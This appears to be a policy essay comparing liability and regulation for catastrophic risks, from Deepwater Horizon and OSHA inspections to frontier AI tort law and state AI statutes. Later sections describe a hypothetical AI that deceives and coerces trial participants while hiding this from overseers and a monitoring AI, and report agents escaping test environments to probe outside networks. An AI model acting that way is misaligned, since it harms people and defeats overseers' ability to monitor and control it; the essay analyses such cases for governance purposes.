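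A human cause can make a disaster more likely. An attacker can adapt to defences, and better technology may make dangerous viruses easier to produce. These are good reasons to raise the estimated chance of an engineered pandemic. Once a government has done that, it would count the same reasons twice if it also gave the risk extra weight for being human-caused.

### Do people's reactions support the argument?

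In *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (2014), Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin report four experiments on how people judge harm. Participants rated the same outcome, such as a number of birds killed by an oil spill, as worse when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants' feelings about the case statistically accounted for the difference. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical information about the risks.

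The result for the birds fits the view that human causation matters morally. Participants may have been reacting to the wrongdoing as well as the damage, or they may have assumed that a careless company would cause another spill. But human causation can't easily explain the result for nuclear power, because people build both solar panels and reactors. Dislike of nuclear power seems to have affected how participants judged the same numbers, and Siegrist and Sütterlin describe this as a source of biased decisions. A regulator who shared the bias might spend too much on reactor safety and too little on dangers that people find less frightening.

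People seem to do less for victims of human-caused disasters than for victims of natural ones, even though human-caused harm makes them angrier. In *Donating to Disaster Victims* (2011), Hanna Zagefka and colleagues told some participants that drought had caused a famine and others that armed conflict had. People were more willing to give when the cause was natural. A comparison of two real disasters, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the conflict in Darfur, Sudan, gave a similar result. Donors tended to blame the victims of human-caused disasters more, and to think these victims were doing less to help themselves.

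Donors' tendency to give less when people caused a disaster is a poor guide to what victims deserve, since a child in a famine is no more to blame for a war than for a drought. It is also unclear how far this tendency extends to technological disasters, because donors may see people in a war zone as taking part in the conflict, and few would think this of a family living next to a chemical plant. If donors react the same way to industrial accidents, the victims can expect less charity than flood victims, which gives governments another reason to prevent such accidents.

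## What prevention can do and how regulators fail

Every tool for preventing a technological disaster, from licensing a plant to shutting it down, makes up for some weakness in lawsuits or disaster relief. But each tool also requires information that the authority using it may not have.

### Tools for acting before harm

| Tool | When it acts | Weakness it makes up for | What the authority must know |
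|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before the activity starts | A firm that could never pay for the harm has little to lose | Whether the applicant is competent and the activity is worth its risk |
| Required precaution | Before or during operation | The threat of damages is too weak to make the firm act | Which precaution works and roughly what it costs |
| Safety case | Before operation, with updates | Courts examine a firm's safety plans only after an accident | Whether the firm's own analysis is sound |
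| Inspection | During operation | Victims cannot sue over a danger they cannot see | Where to go and what to look for |
| Incident report | After an accident or near miss | Disasters are too rare to teach much | Whether firms report honestly |
| Stop order | When danger appears | Money cannot undo the harm | Whether the danger justifies the lost output |
| Risk tax | Every year | Nobody may be able to sue or pay afterwards | How likely and how large the harm is |
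| Injunction | When someone sues early enough | Damages would come too late | Whether the evidence shows that harm is likely |

In the running example, the firm won't spend $50 million on a precaution against a $10 billion accident because it has only $1 billion to lose. A regulator can require the precaution or charge a tax equal to the expected harm, which would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million if the firm took the precaution. Unlike the rule, the tax makes the firm pay for the risk that remains, but the regulator needs better estimates to set it. If the regulator wrongly thought the precaution cut the yearly chance of an accident only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, the tax would fall by just $20 million and the firm would not take the precaution.

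Safety cases are meant for situations where the firm understands its plant much better than the regulator does. Britain began to require them offshore after a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The operator has to work out what could go wrong on its particular installation, explain how it and its contractors will control the danger, and persuade the regulator that the plan is good enough. After the 2010 oil rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted the United States to adopt a similar system alongside fixed rules. According to *Hazards* magazine's *Rotten example* (2011), American critics say the British approach is secretive and trusts oil companies too much. A regulator with too few good engineers could also approve a weak case because it is long and looks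 thorough.

Incident reports help because near misses are much more common than disasters. If a plant has a 2 percent chance of an accident each year and fifty near misses for every accident, it will have about one near miss a year. But a firm that expects a fine after each report has a reason not to report. The National Commission noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

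Stop orders can work quickly, but they are expensive when the authority can't tell which operators are dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the government suspended deepwater drilling on every rig in the Gulf, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Rig workers told the National Commission about mounting bills and the threat of losing their homes.

### Do inspections prevent injuries?

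Comparing inspected workplaces with others can be misleading, because inspectors usually visit a workplace for a reason. An inspection can look effective because the workplace had just had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. It can also look useless if the workplace has persistent problems and stays dangerous. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can produce "highly inaccurate results".

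California's safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random, which gets around this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The likely ranges are wide, about 2 to 18 percent for the injury rate and 8 to 51 percent for the cost. Inspections did not seem to reduce jobs or sales, or to make firms more likely to close.

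The agency selected workplaces for inspection at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves because they did not have the list from which the agency drew its sample, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study. They matched workplaces by industry, region and other characteristics, and showed that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The review rates the evidence as moderate because some other difference between the groups could have contributed to the result.

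A larger trial had a properly random comparison group, because the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The same three researchers followed 13,251 workplaces that were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being chosen reduced injuries that kept someone off work by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least that large in either direction would still appear about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On this estimate, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries and cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on fixing problems.

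*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, gives a higher estimate of 2.4 serious injuries prevented per federal inspection over five years, a fall of 9 percent. The difference may come partly from the longer period and partly from how the two estimates treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. The researchers also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. Better targeting matters because OSHA covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 percent of them (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024).

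Given these studies, inspections probably reduce common injuries, but a similar trial for rare disasters would take far too long. Suppose inspections cut a plant's yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and researchers compared 50 inspected plants with 50 uninspected ones. They would need more than 45 years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Inspectors cannot find the plants most likely to have a disaster by looking for those with many injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* notes that targeting by injury rate misses firms with dangerous conditions that "have not yet caused grave harm". A company can prevent most slips and falls and still neglect the pressure in a well. The Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work before it exploded in 2010.

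### Ignorance, capture and blame

Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate, so they often write one rule for plants that differ. Suppose an accident would do $200 million of harm at one plant and $9.8 billion at another, but the regulator knows only that the average is $5 billion. If the yearly chance of an accident is $500,000 divided by what a plant spends on care that year, the best spending is $10 million a year at the less dangerous plant and $70 million at the more dangerous one. The regulator's best single standard is $50 million, which is $40 million too much for the less dangerous plant and $20 million too little for the other.

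A regulator may also know what to do and fail to do it. Economists and political scientists call an agency captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery. If a rule would cost each of ten companies $50 million a year and save each of a million residents $1,000 a year in expected harm, the residents would gain twice as much as the companies would lose. But each company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while few residents would write a letter. The agency may also depend on the industry for information and for its staff's next jobs.

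Officials can be too strict as well. An official who approves a product that kills ten people may have to explain it to a legislature, but probably won't have to explain delaying a product that would have saved a hundred, because nobody can identify those people. Excessive caution seems more likely where the public follows each decision, as with new medicines, and regulatory capture where only the industry is paying attention. An agency can also swing from one to the other after a disaster.

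Whether these failures count against prevention depends on what would happen without the regulator. In the running example, the $50 million precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm. A regulator that overestimated its benefit by half would still be right to require it. But if the precaution prevented only $35 million of harm, the same error would lead the regulator to require it even though it costs more than it saves. Mistakes do less damage when the regulator begins with precautions whose benefits greatly exceed their costs.

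### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that governments rely too much on anticipation, meaning predicting dangers and preventing them. He preferred resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it appears and to learn from it. He reasoned that since nobody can foresee most dangers, a society that tries to prevent them all will waste money on many that never arrive, and will have less wealth and knowledge to deal with the ones that do.

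Suppose a city faces ten possible accidents, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm. For $10 million a year, it could either prevent one of them completely or improve its emergency services enough to reduce the harm from all ten by a fifth. Prevention would save $10 million a year on average, and better emergency services would save $20 million. Resilience is the better choice here because the city doesn't have to guess which accident will happen. If one of the accidents would do $10 billion of harm, preventing it would be much better, saving $100 million a year compared with $38 million from better emergency services.

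Wildavsky accepted that anticipation can work where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Many industrial hazards fit that description. Engineers know that gas under pressure can escape from a well, even if they can't say which well will fail. Resilience also requires survivors who can recover, so it can't help with extinction.

Resilience also has to be paid for in advance, but this is often neglected. The National Commission found that responders in the Gulf in 2010 were still using the same kinds of floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers used in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* spill 21 years earlier. Companies had moved into much deeper water without a proven way to close a blown-out well there. A government may therefore need to require resilience, as it does precautions, by making operators show before they drill that they can contain a spill.

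### Huber's second best

The lawyer and engineer Peter Huber argued in "Safety and the Second Best" (1985) that attempts to control new risks could make people less safe. He said that new technologies often replace something more dangerous, and that courts overlook this when they hold a new product's maker liable for the harm it does. For example, an old pesticide might kill ten people a year, and a new one would kill four if everyone switched to it. If a safety rule halved the new pesticide's risk but raised its price so much that half of the users kept the old one, six people would die each year instead of four.

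He mainly criticised the courts, which see the person a vaccine injured but not the many people it protected. *The Writing on the Wall* (1986), published by the National Academy of Engineering, lists activities that legislatures had already shielded from full liability, including aviation, nuclear power, swine flu vaccination and hazardous waste cleanup. He took this as a sign that legislators recognised the courts' limits, but it could equally be a sign that industries lobby well for protection.

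Huber's point about substitution is right, and a regulator that ignores it can do a lot of harm. But somebody has to show that the new technology replaces a more dangerous one. Deepwater drilling, for example, may displace some drilling on land, or it may add to the total. A government can also apply the stricter standard to the old product, which would remove the advantage the pesticide rule gave it.

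He also wanted companies that complied with regulations to be immune from lawsuits. As De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) note in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, this assumes that regulators are better than courts at deciding how much risk to allow. That assumption was badly wrong for offshore drilling in 2010.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo for BP, about 50 miles off Louisiana. Oil and gas rushed up the well and the rig exploded, killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days.

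The crew had been preparing to seal the well and leave it for another rig. To check the cement at the bottom, they ran a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flows in. The readings repeatedly showed that oil and gas were flowing in, but the men on the rig explained the readings away and declared the test a success. According to the National Commission, federal rules neither required this test nor specified how to run it or interpret the results.

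One federal rule did apply to the work. It normally required companies to place a temporary cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor, and it allowed exceptions only if they were at least as safe. BP asked to place one 3,300 feet down. An official at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the agency in charge, approved the request in less than 90 minutes, and it isn't clear how he checked that the deeper plug would be at least as safe.

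MMS had too few engineers for its work. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) found that requests to change drilling permits in the New Orleans district had risen from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, while staffing had not kept up. Engineers on call at night could not open the permit database. Some companies called one district office after another until they found an engineer who would approve their request. Even during the drilling suspension after the accident, one operator got permission this way before officials told it not to drill.

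MMS inspectors had no standard training or certification. A much earlier review by the National Academies found that they worked through a checklist with only a few items on general safety, such as whether the crew was taking "necessary precautions". It also found that MMS carried out fewer surprise inspections in the Gulf than it had planned because it was short of staff.

MMS was poorly funded, and it also collected money from offshore leases while policing safety, which gave it what the National Commission called a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). It tried under several administrations to make companies adopt a documented safety-management system, but industry opposition delayed the rule until September 2010, five months after the explosion. It also dropped a plan to collect more data on incidents after the White House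 budget office agreed with companies that the plan would cost too much. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device meant to shut a well in a blowout might not work in deep water, but MMS required no changes.

Better reporting might have helped prevent the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Four months earlier, gas had entered a North Sea well where another rig owned by Transocean, the Deepwater Horizon's owner, was working. That crew had also declared a pressure test a success, but it closed the well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but by its own account they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

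Liability was also weak in law, because the Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. If such a cap held in the running example, the $50 million precaution would save even a very rich company only $750,000 a year. A separate fund, financed by a tax of 8 cents on every barrel of oil, could pay up to $1 billion more for some kinds of damage. The tax rate was the same for careful and careless companies. The Heritage Foundation's *Oil Spill Liability* argued that this arrangement separated companies' behaviour from their financial risk.

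BP waived the cap and put $20 billion into an account for private claims. By December 2010 the claims office had paid more than $2.4 billion to over 164,000 claimants, although some complained of delays and low offers. Victims were fortunate that the company responsible was so large.

BP's wealth did not make it careful, however. The National Commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk at Macondo. Each had a safer alternative, and seven clearly saved time. The Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money. BP seems to have had no system for checking whether its quicker methods were as safe. Liability theory assumes that a company weighs its expected losses against the cost of care, but nobody seems to have done this at Macondo.

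The accident is awkward for advocates of either liability or regulation, because a company with plenty to lose took too little care and a regulator with the power to stop it approved what it asked for. But we can't tell from one disaster how many others the threat of lawsuits or inspections had prevented. It is also weak evidence of how a well-funded and independent regulator would have performed, because MMS was neither.

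The government later split MMS so that one agency would no longer both collect the revenue and enforce the safety rules. William Reilly, the Commission's co-chairman, welcomed the change but thought it was not enough, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission* (2011). The Commission also wanted Congress to raise the liability cap significantly. Boesch (2013), a Commission member, told Congress three years after the spill that lawmakers had still not dealt with liability limits.

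### Why use both

Regulators can't see everything that makes a plant safe. Suppose the firm with $1 billion could also spend $5 million a year on a second precaution, such as giving its crews more time to investigate odd readings. This would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points and prevent $60 million of expected harm a year. A regulator cannot tell whether the firm is taking this precaution, so no rule can require it. But under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm 0.6 percent of $1 billion, or $6 million a year, in expected liability, so the firm will take it without being told.

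Liability therefore leads the firm to take the cheap precaution that the regulator can't see, but the firm takes the expensive one only if a rule requires it. The table leaves out the cost of running the courts and the regulator.

| Policy | Spending on care | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2 percent | $200 million | $200 million |
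| Liability alone | $5 million | 1.4 percent | $140 million | $145 million |
| Rule alone | $50 million | 1 percent | $100 million | $150 million |
| Both | $55 million | 0.4 percent | $40 million | $95 million |

The $6 million saving is only just enough to justify the second precaution, and many changes could make it too small. If courts held the firm liable for only 80 percent of its accidents, the precaution would save it $4.8 million and the firm would stop taking it. The firm would also stop if the law capped its liability at $75 million, or if an insurer covered the whole loss without seeing what the firm's crews did. Huber's immunity for companies that obey the rules would have the same effect, because the firm would owe nothing once it had taken the $50 million precaution.

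The example also assumes that the second precaution works equally well whether or not the firm has taken the first. Suppose it instead removed 30 percent of the existing risk. Once the rule had cut the chance of an accident to 1 percent, the second precaution would reduce it by only 0.3 percentage points and save the firm $3 million. The firm would drop it, and adding the rule to liability would raise the total yearly cost from $145 million to $150 million. To get both precautions, the government would also have to make sure that the firm had at least $1.67 billion to lose.

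In Shavell's model of joint use, liability can also make up for a regulator's ignorance. The two plants should spend $10 million and $70 million on care. If their owners can pay for any accident but courts hold them liable only 64 percent of the time, liability alone would lead them to spend $8 million and $56 million. The regulator could then lower its standard from $50 million to $10 million. The less dangerous plant would spend the right amount, and the other would still spend $56 million because of the threat of lawsuits. Nearly all the benefit in this case comes from liability.

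Combining regulation with liability does not always work better than using one alone. In Shavell's model, a rule adds nothing if injurers can pay in full and victims always sue, and liability adds nothing if injurers have so little to lose, or so little chance of being sued, that none of them would do more than the rule requires. Shavell also considers a hazard that the regulator understands better than the firms do. If firms underestimate the danger, they take too little care under liability alone, even when they can pay, and a rule can correct this. Before Macondo, a regulator that had collected reports of near misses from the whole industry might have understood the danger better than the firms did.

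Courts can make mistakes too. A 1990 article by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson assumes that firms cannot be sure how much care a court will demand. That uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care, which a clear rule can correct. But if the rule required the ideal amount, firms would take even more care to avoid being found negligent by mistake, so the regulator should require somewhat less than it would if there were no lawsuits. Patrick Schmitz later objected that there is no reason in this model to keep lawsuits, since the regulator could simply require the ideal amount of care. The hidden precaution provides such a reason.

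De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that a modest rule can sometimes lead a firm to take full care. Under negligence, a firm with $2 billion in assets can spend $50 million on full care and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to lose $40 million a year, so it spends nothing. If a regulator requires only a $20 million precaution that cuts the chance of an accident to 1.6 percent, a firm that stops there expects to lose another $32 million in damages, for a total of $52 million. Spending the full $50 million and owing nothing is then cheaper.

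The regulator in this example doesn't need to know the ideal level of care, only a minimum high enough that carelessness no longer saves the firm money. This helps an agency with few experts. But the firm with $1 billion would do only the minimum, because its total cost would then be $36 million. For a firm that poor, the regulator has to find out what the full precaution is and require it.

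## Liability and regulation for advanced AI

An AI model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon could do more harm than its developer could pay for. Legal scholars who write about AI mostly accept this. They disagree about whether to reform liability law to handle such risks or to rely mainly on regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a secondary role: it could fill the gap until legislatures regulated frontier AI, and support the rules afterwards. Some of their reasons for limiting its role also apply to other technologies: lawsuits take years, victims may not be able to prove what caused their harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

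How much liability deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose five developers could each release a model that would earn $1 billion and do $2 billion of expected harm. If their estimates of the harm range from $500 million to $4 billion, the most optimistic developer releases its model, because it expects to profit even after paying damages. A required safety test would apply to that developer regardless of its estimate.

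The law professor Gabriel Weil replied that August in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), which contrasts AI with climate change. A government can measure and tax a power station's carbon emissions, but nobody can trace a particular flood to that station. Weil thinks that with AI, the risk of a particular decision is hard to price beforehand, but the harm will often be traceable to one system and the company behind it.

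Weil also doubts that regulators could write adequate rules, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A rule can make every company adopt a known precaution, but it is a poor way to get them to invent new ones. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for new precautions, since it pays for any accident it fails to prevent. This is an advantage over both regulation and negligence, but only while the developer expects to be able to pay.

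Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is wary of both approaches. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that volunteer, and that the law in return protect those developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. He also opposes requiring the government to approve each model. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes him calling one such bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His scheme would depend heavily on the certifiers, since a certified developer would have little to lose from neglecting a safeguard against misuse that the certifiers could not see.

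### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that no court could collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system. He proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 people ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system that deceives its overseers and might have done something much worse.

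Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would have the court add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim. The developer can still pay because the catastrophe has not happened.

This award charges for the whole risk only if a small accident is sure to happen first. Let q be the chance of the catastrophe, L the harm it would do, and r the chance of a smaller accident that ends in a successful lawsuit. As with multiplied damages for companies that often escape liability, the court has to divide the expected harm by r, which gives an award of

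qL / r

If a developer has a 10 percent chance of having to pay for a near miss, an award of $2 billion costs it only $200 million on average, and the court would have to award $20 billion to bring the average cost to $2 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, the right award is $200 billion, and the developer may be unable to pay for the near miss, just as it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely.

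It could also lead developers to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If r is 10 percent and the award is $20 billion, the developer's expected damages are $2 billion. One precaution costs $300 million and halves the chance of catastrophe. If the court can see this and halves the award, the precaution saves the developer $1 billion in expected damages. Another precaution costs $50 million and prevents nine out of ten small accidents, but does nothing about the catastrophe. It saves $1.8 billion. Once the developer has bought the second precaution, the first would save only another $100 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

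A court that noticed this could raise the award to $200 billion, but the developer might again be unable to pay. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents might not reduce the large risk proportionally, but sees no strong reason to expect this. That seems too optimistic, because a developer can see and correct failures that have already occurred much more easily than those that have not yet appeared.

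American law would need to change too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove in cases like the clinical trial. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The size of the award is a harder problem, since $2 billion is 200 times the victims' own losses. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and a state legislature cannot override that ruling.

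The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier, before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator can sometimes use a rougher estimate than a jury, whose estimate determines the size of the award. A $10 million test that would remove a tenth of the expected harm is worth requiring whether that harm is $200 million or $2 billion.

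Weil would also require developers to buy more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. Developers would then pay before any accident, and he admits that the requirement is partly regulation. The proposal is more promising than punitive damages where warnings are rare, provided that an insurer will sell the coverage.

### Negligence when the developer could go bankrupt

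In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. One reason he gives is that a developer too poor to pay for a disaster, like the firm with $3 billion in the running example, usually has more incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability.

He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each, including safety spending and the expected loss from an accident.

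| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost if the court requires the $50 million programme | Developer's cost if the court requires the $200 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
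| $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1 percent | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million programme. Under negligence, it chooses the better $50 million programme if the court treats that as reasonable care. The $200 million programme is best for society, but if the court requires it as reasonable care, the developer goes back to spending $10 million because it would rather risk losing $5 billion than spend $200 million to avoid liability. It would choose the best programme only if its assets exceeded $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability.

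Negligence liability helps, but not enough to make a developer with few assets take the best care. Even the leading developers may be unable to pay for a disaster, because much of an AI company's value consists of profits that investors expect in the future. A disaster could wipe out that value before any court ordered the company to pay.

Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that has caused a huge accident and expects to lose the lawsuit may take more risks while it waits for judgment. Success might earn it enough to survive, and it has little left to lose from another accident.

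Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. Weil argues that if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself be careless, and cites courts that have said the same of drugs too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument seems stronger, since a jury is unlikely to excuse a developer for releasing a model it knew it could not control. Strict liability still has the advantage of making the developer pay for risks that a jury would consider reasonable.

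### Proving what the model did

Several families have already sued AI companies over relatives' suicides, which they blame on what chatbots wrote. A federal court in Florida let one such case go ahead in 2025, and in January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases. OpenAI, which faces similar claims, denies that it was careless.

Records of the conversations can show what a chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than most asbestos victims had. It is harder to prove that the person would otherwise have lived, or that the developer's carelessness caused the death. A family that proved the company cut short its safety tests would still have to prove that longer tests would have prevented the death. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many negligence claims. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax it, as they did for asbestos. In a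 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could infer that the act caused it.

He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour when it is plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would help people who cannot find an expert witness because many experts have worked for the leading developers or rely on them for access to models.

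These changes would do much less to help a bank theft victim who never learns that the thief used AI. When a criminal misuses a model, the victim must also show that the developer should have foreseen the misuse and guarded against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect state courts to differ on this, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for shootings. Developers have publicly warned about misuse, which will make it harder for them to claim they could not have foreseen it.

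### Open weights and foreign courts

A developer can keep a model on its own computers, where it can record how people use it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and let anyone run a copy. Publishing the weights usually makes misuse more likely and harder to trace. Suppose an unpublished model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $1 billion of harm, and victims could trace 60 percent of such attacks. The developer's expected liability is $6 million. If publishing the weights raises the chance of an attack to 3 percent but lets victims trace only 10 percent of attacks, expected harm triples to $30 million while expected liability falls to $3 million.

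Ramakrishnan thinks negligence reduces this perverse incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was careless. But a case will reach a jury only if victims can link the attack to the model. A regulator can ask for evidence about the risk before the developer publishes the weights, which matters because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Even Weil, who wants liability to play the central role, thinks open release may need direct regulation. One of his reasons is that a published model can help competitors catch up and push everyone to take more risks, and no court would hold its developer liable for that harm.

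Liability is also harder to enforce across borders. An American victim who wins a case against a Chinese developer may be unable to collect damages. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Regulators have similarly limited power over foreign companies, though a government can at least bar them from selling their models in its own country.

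### When agents got out

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which a company tests whether its model can write a computer worm, and the worm escapes. In 2026 developers disclosed similar incidents, in which AI agents, systems that act without constant human supervision, got out of test environments and probed other organisations' networks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, none of that year's incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

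Intrusions by AI agents that cause no tangible harm look like the warnings that Weil's proposal needs, but the law may offer the affected organisations no remedy. Suppose an agent keeps breaking into a company's database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends $2 million investigating and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan explains that tort law gives no redress for such an intrusion without tangible harm. A federal statute forbids breaking into computers, but a model cannot violate it because it is not a person. He suggests that courts could borrow from the statute to create a new duty for developers.

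Without such a duty, the company cannot win ordinary damages, which it normally has to win before it can get punitive damages. A near miss that harms nobody may be the most useful kind of warning, because it reveals the danger while doing little damage, but it is also the least likely to reach a court.

The public response was mostly about future rules. CNA's October 2026 report *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Congress had still not passed a federal AI law, and national policy relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. In November, members of both parties in the House of Representatives formed a group to investigate the causes of AI incidents and help write legislation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

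The developers' disclosures were important because outsiders know little about what happens inside these companies. Liability can discourage such openness, because a developer that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence that plaintiffs could use against it, perhaps enough to justify punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve this, because victims would still need evidence that the model caused their injury.

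He proposes that legislatures increase the damages when a developer failed to look for a harm, disclose it, or employ independent investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive, but only after someone had discovered the harm and won a case, so he concludes that governments urgently need to require investigation beforehand. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he had suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are emerging.

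### American laws and bills

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI define a catastrophe by a number of casualties or an amount of damage. They set similar thresholds but use them for very different purposes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. As The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explained when SB 53 was still a bill, these developers must also report safety incidents within 15 days and can be fined for violations. The law gives victims no new right to damages, but it may help them in court, because judges often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

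New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen said the state's safety and transparency legislation for the largest developers puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats).

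The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same thresholds as California. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. For those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, government-licensed organisations would also assess whether their safety measures were adequate.

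Under the bill's standard for adequacy, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this is too weak, because a model with $10 billion of expected benefits and $4 billion of expected harm would pass even if spending another $1 billion on precautions would cut the expected harm to $1 billion. Regulators might correct this through the minimum requirements they set for safety frameworks.

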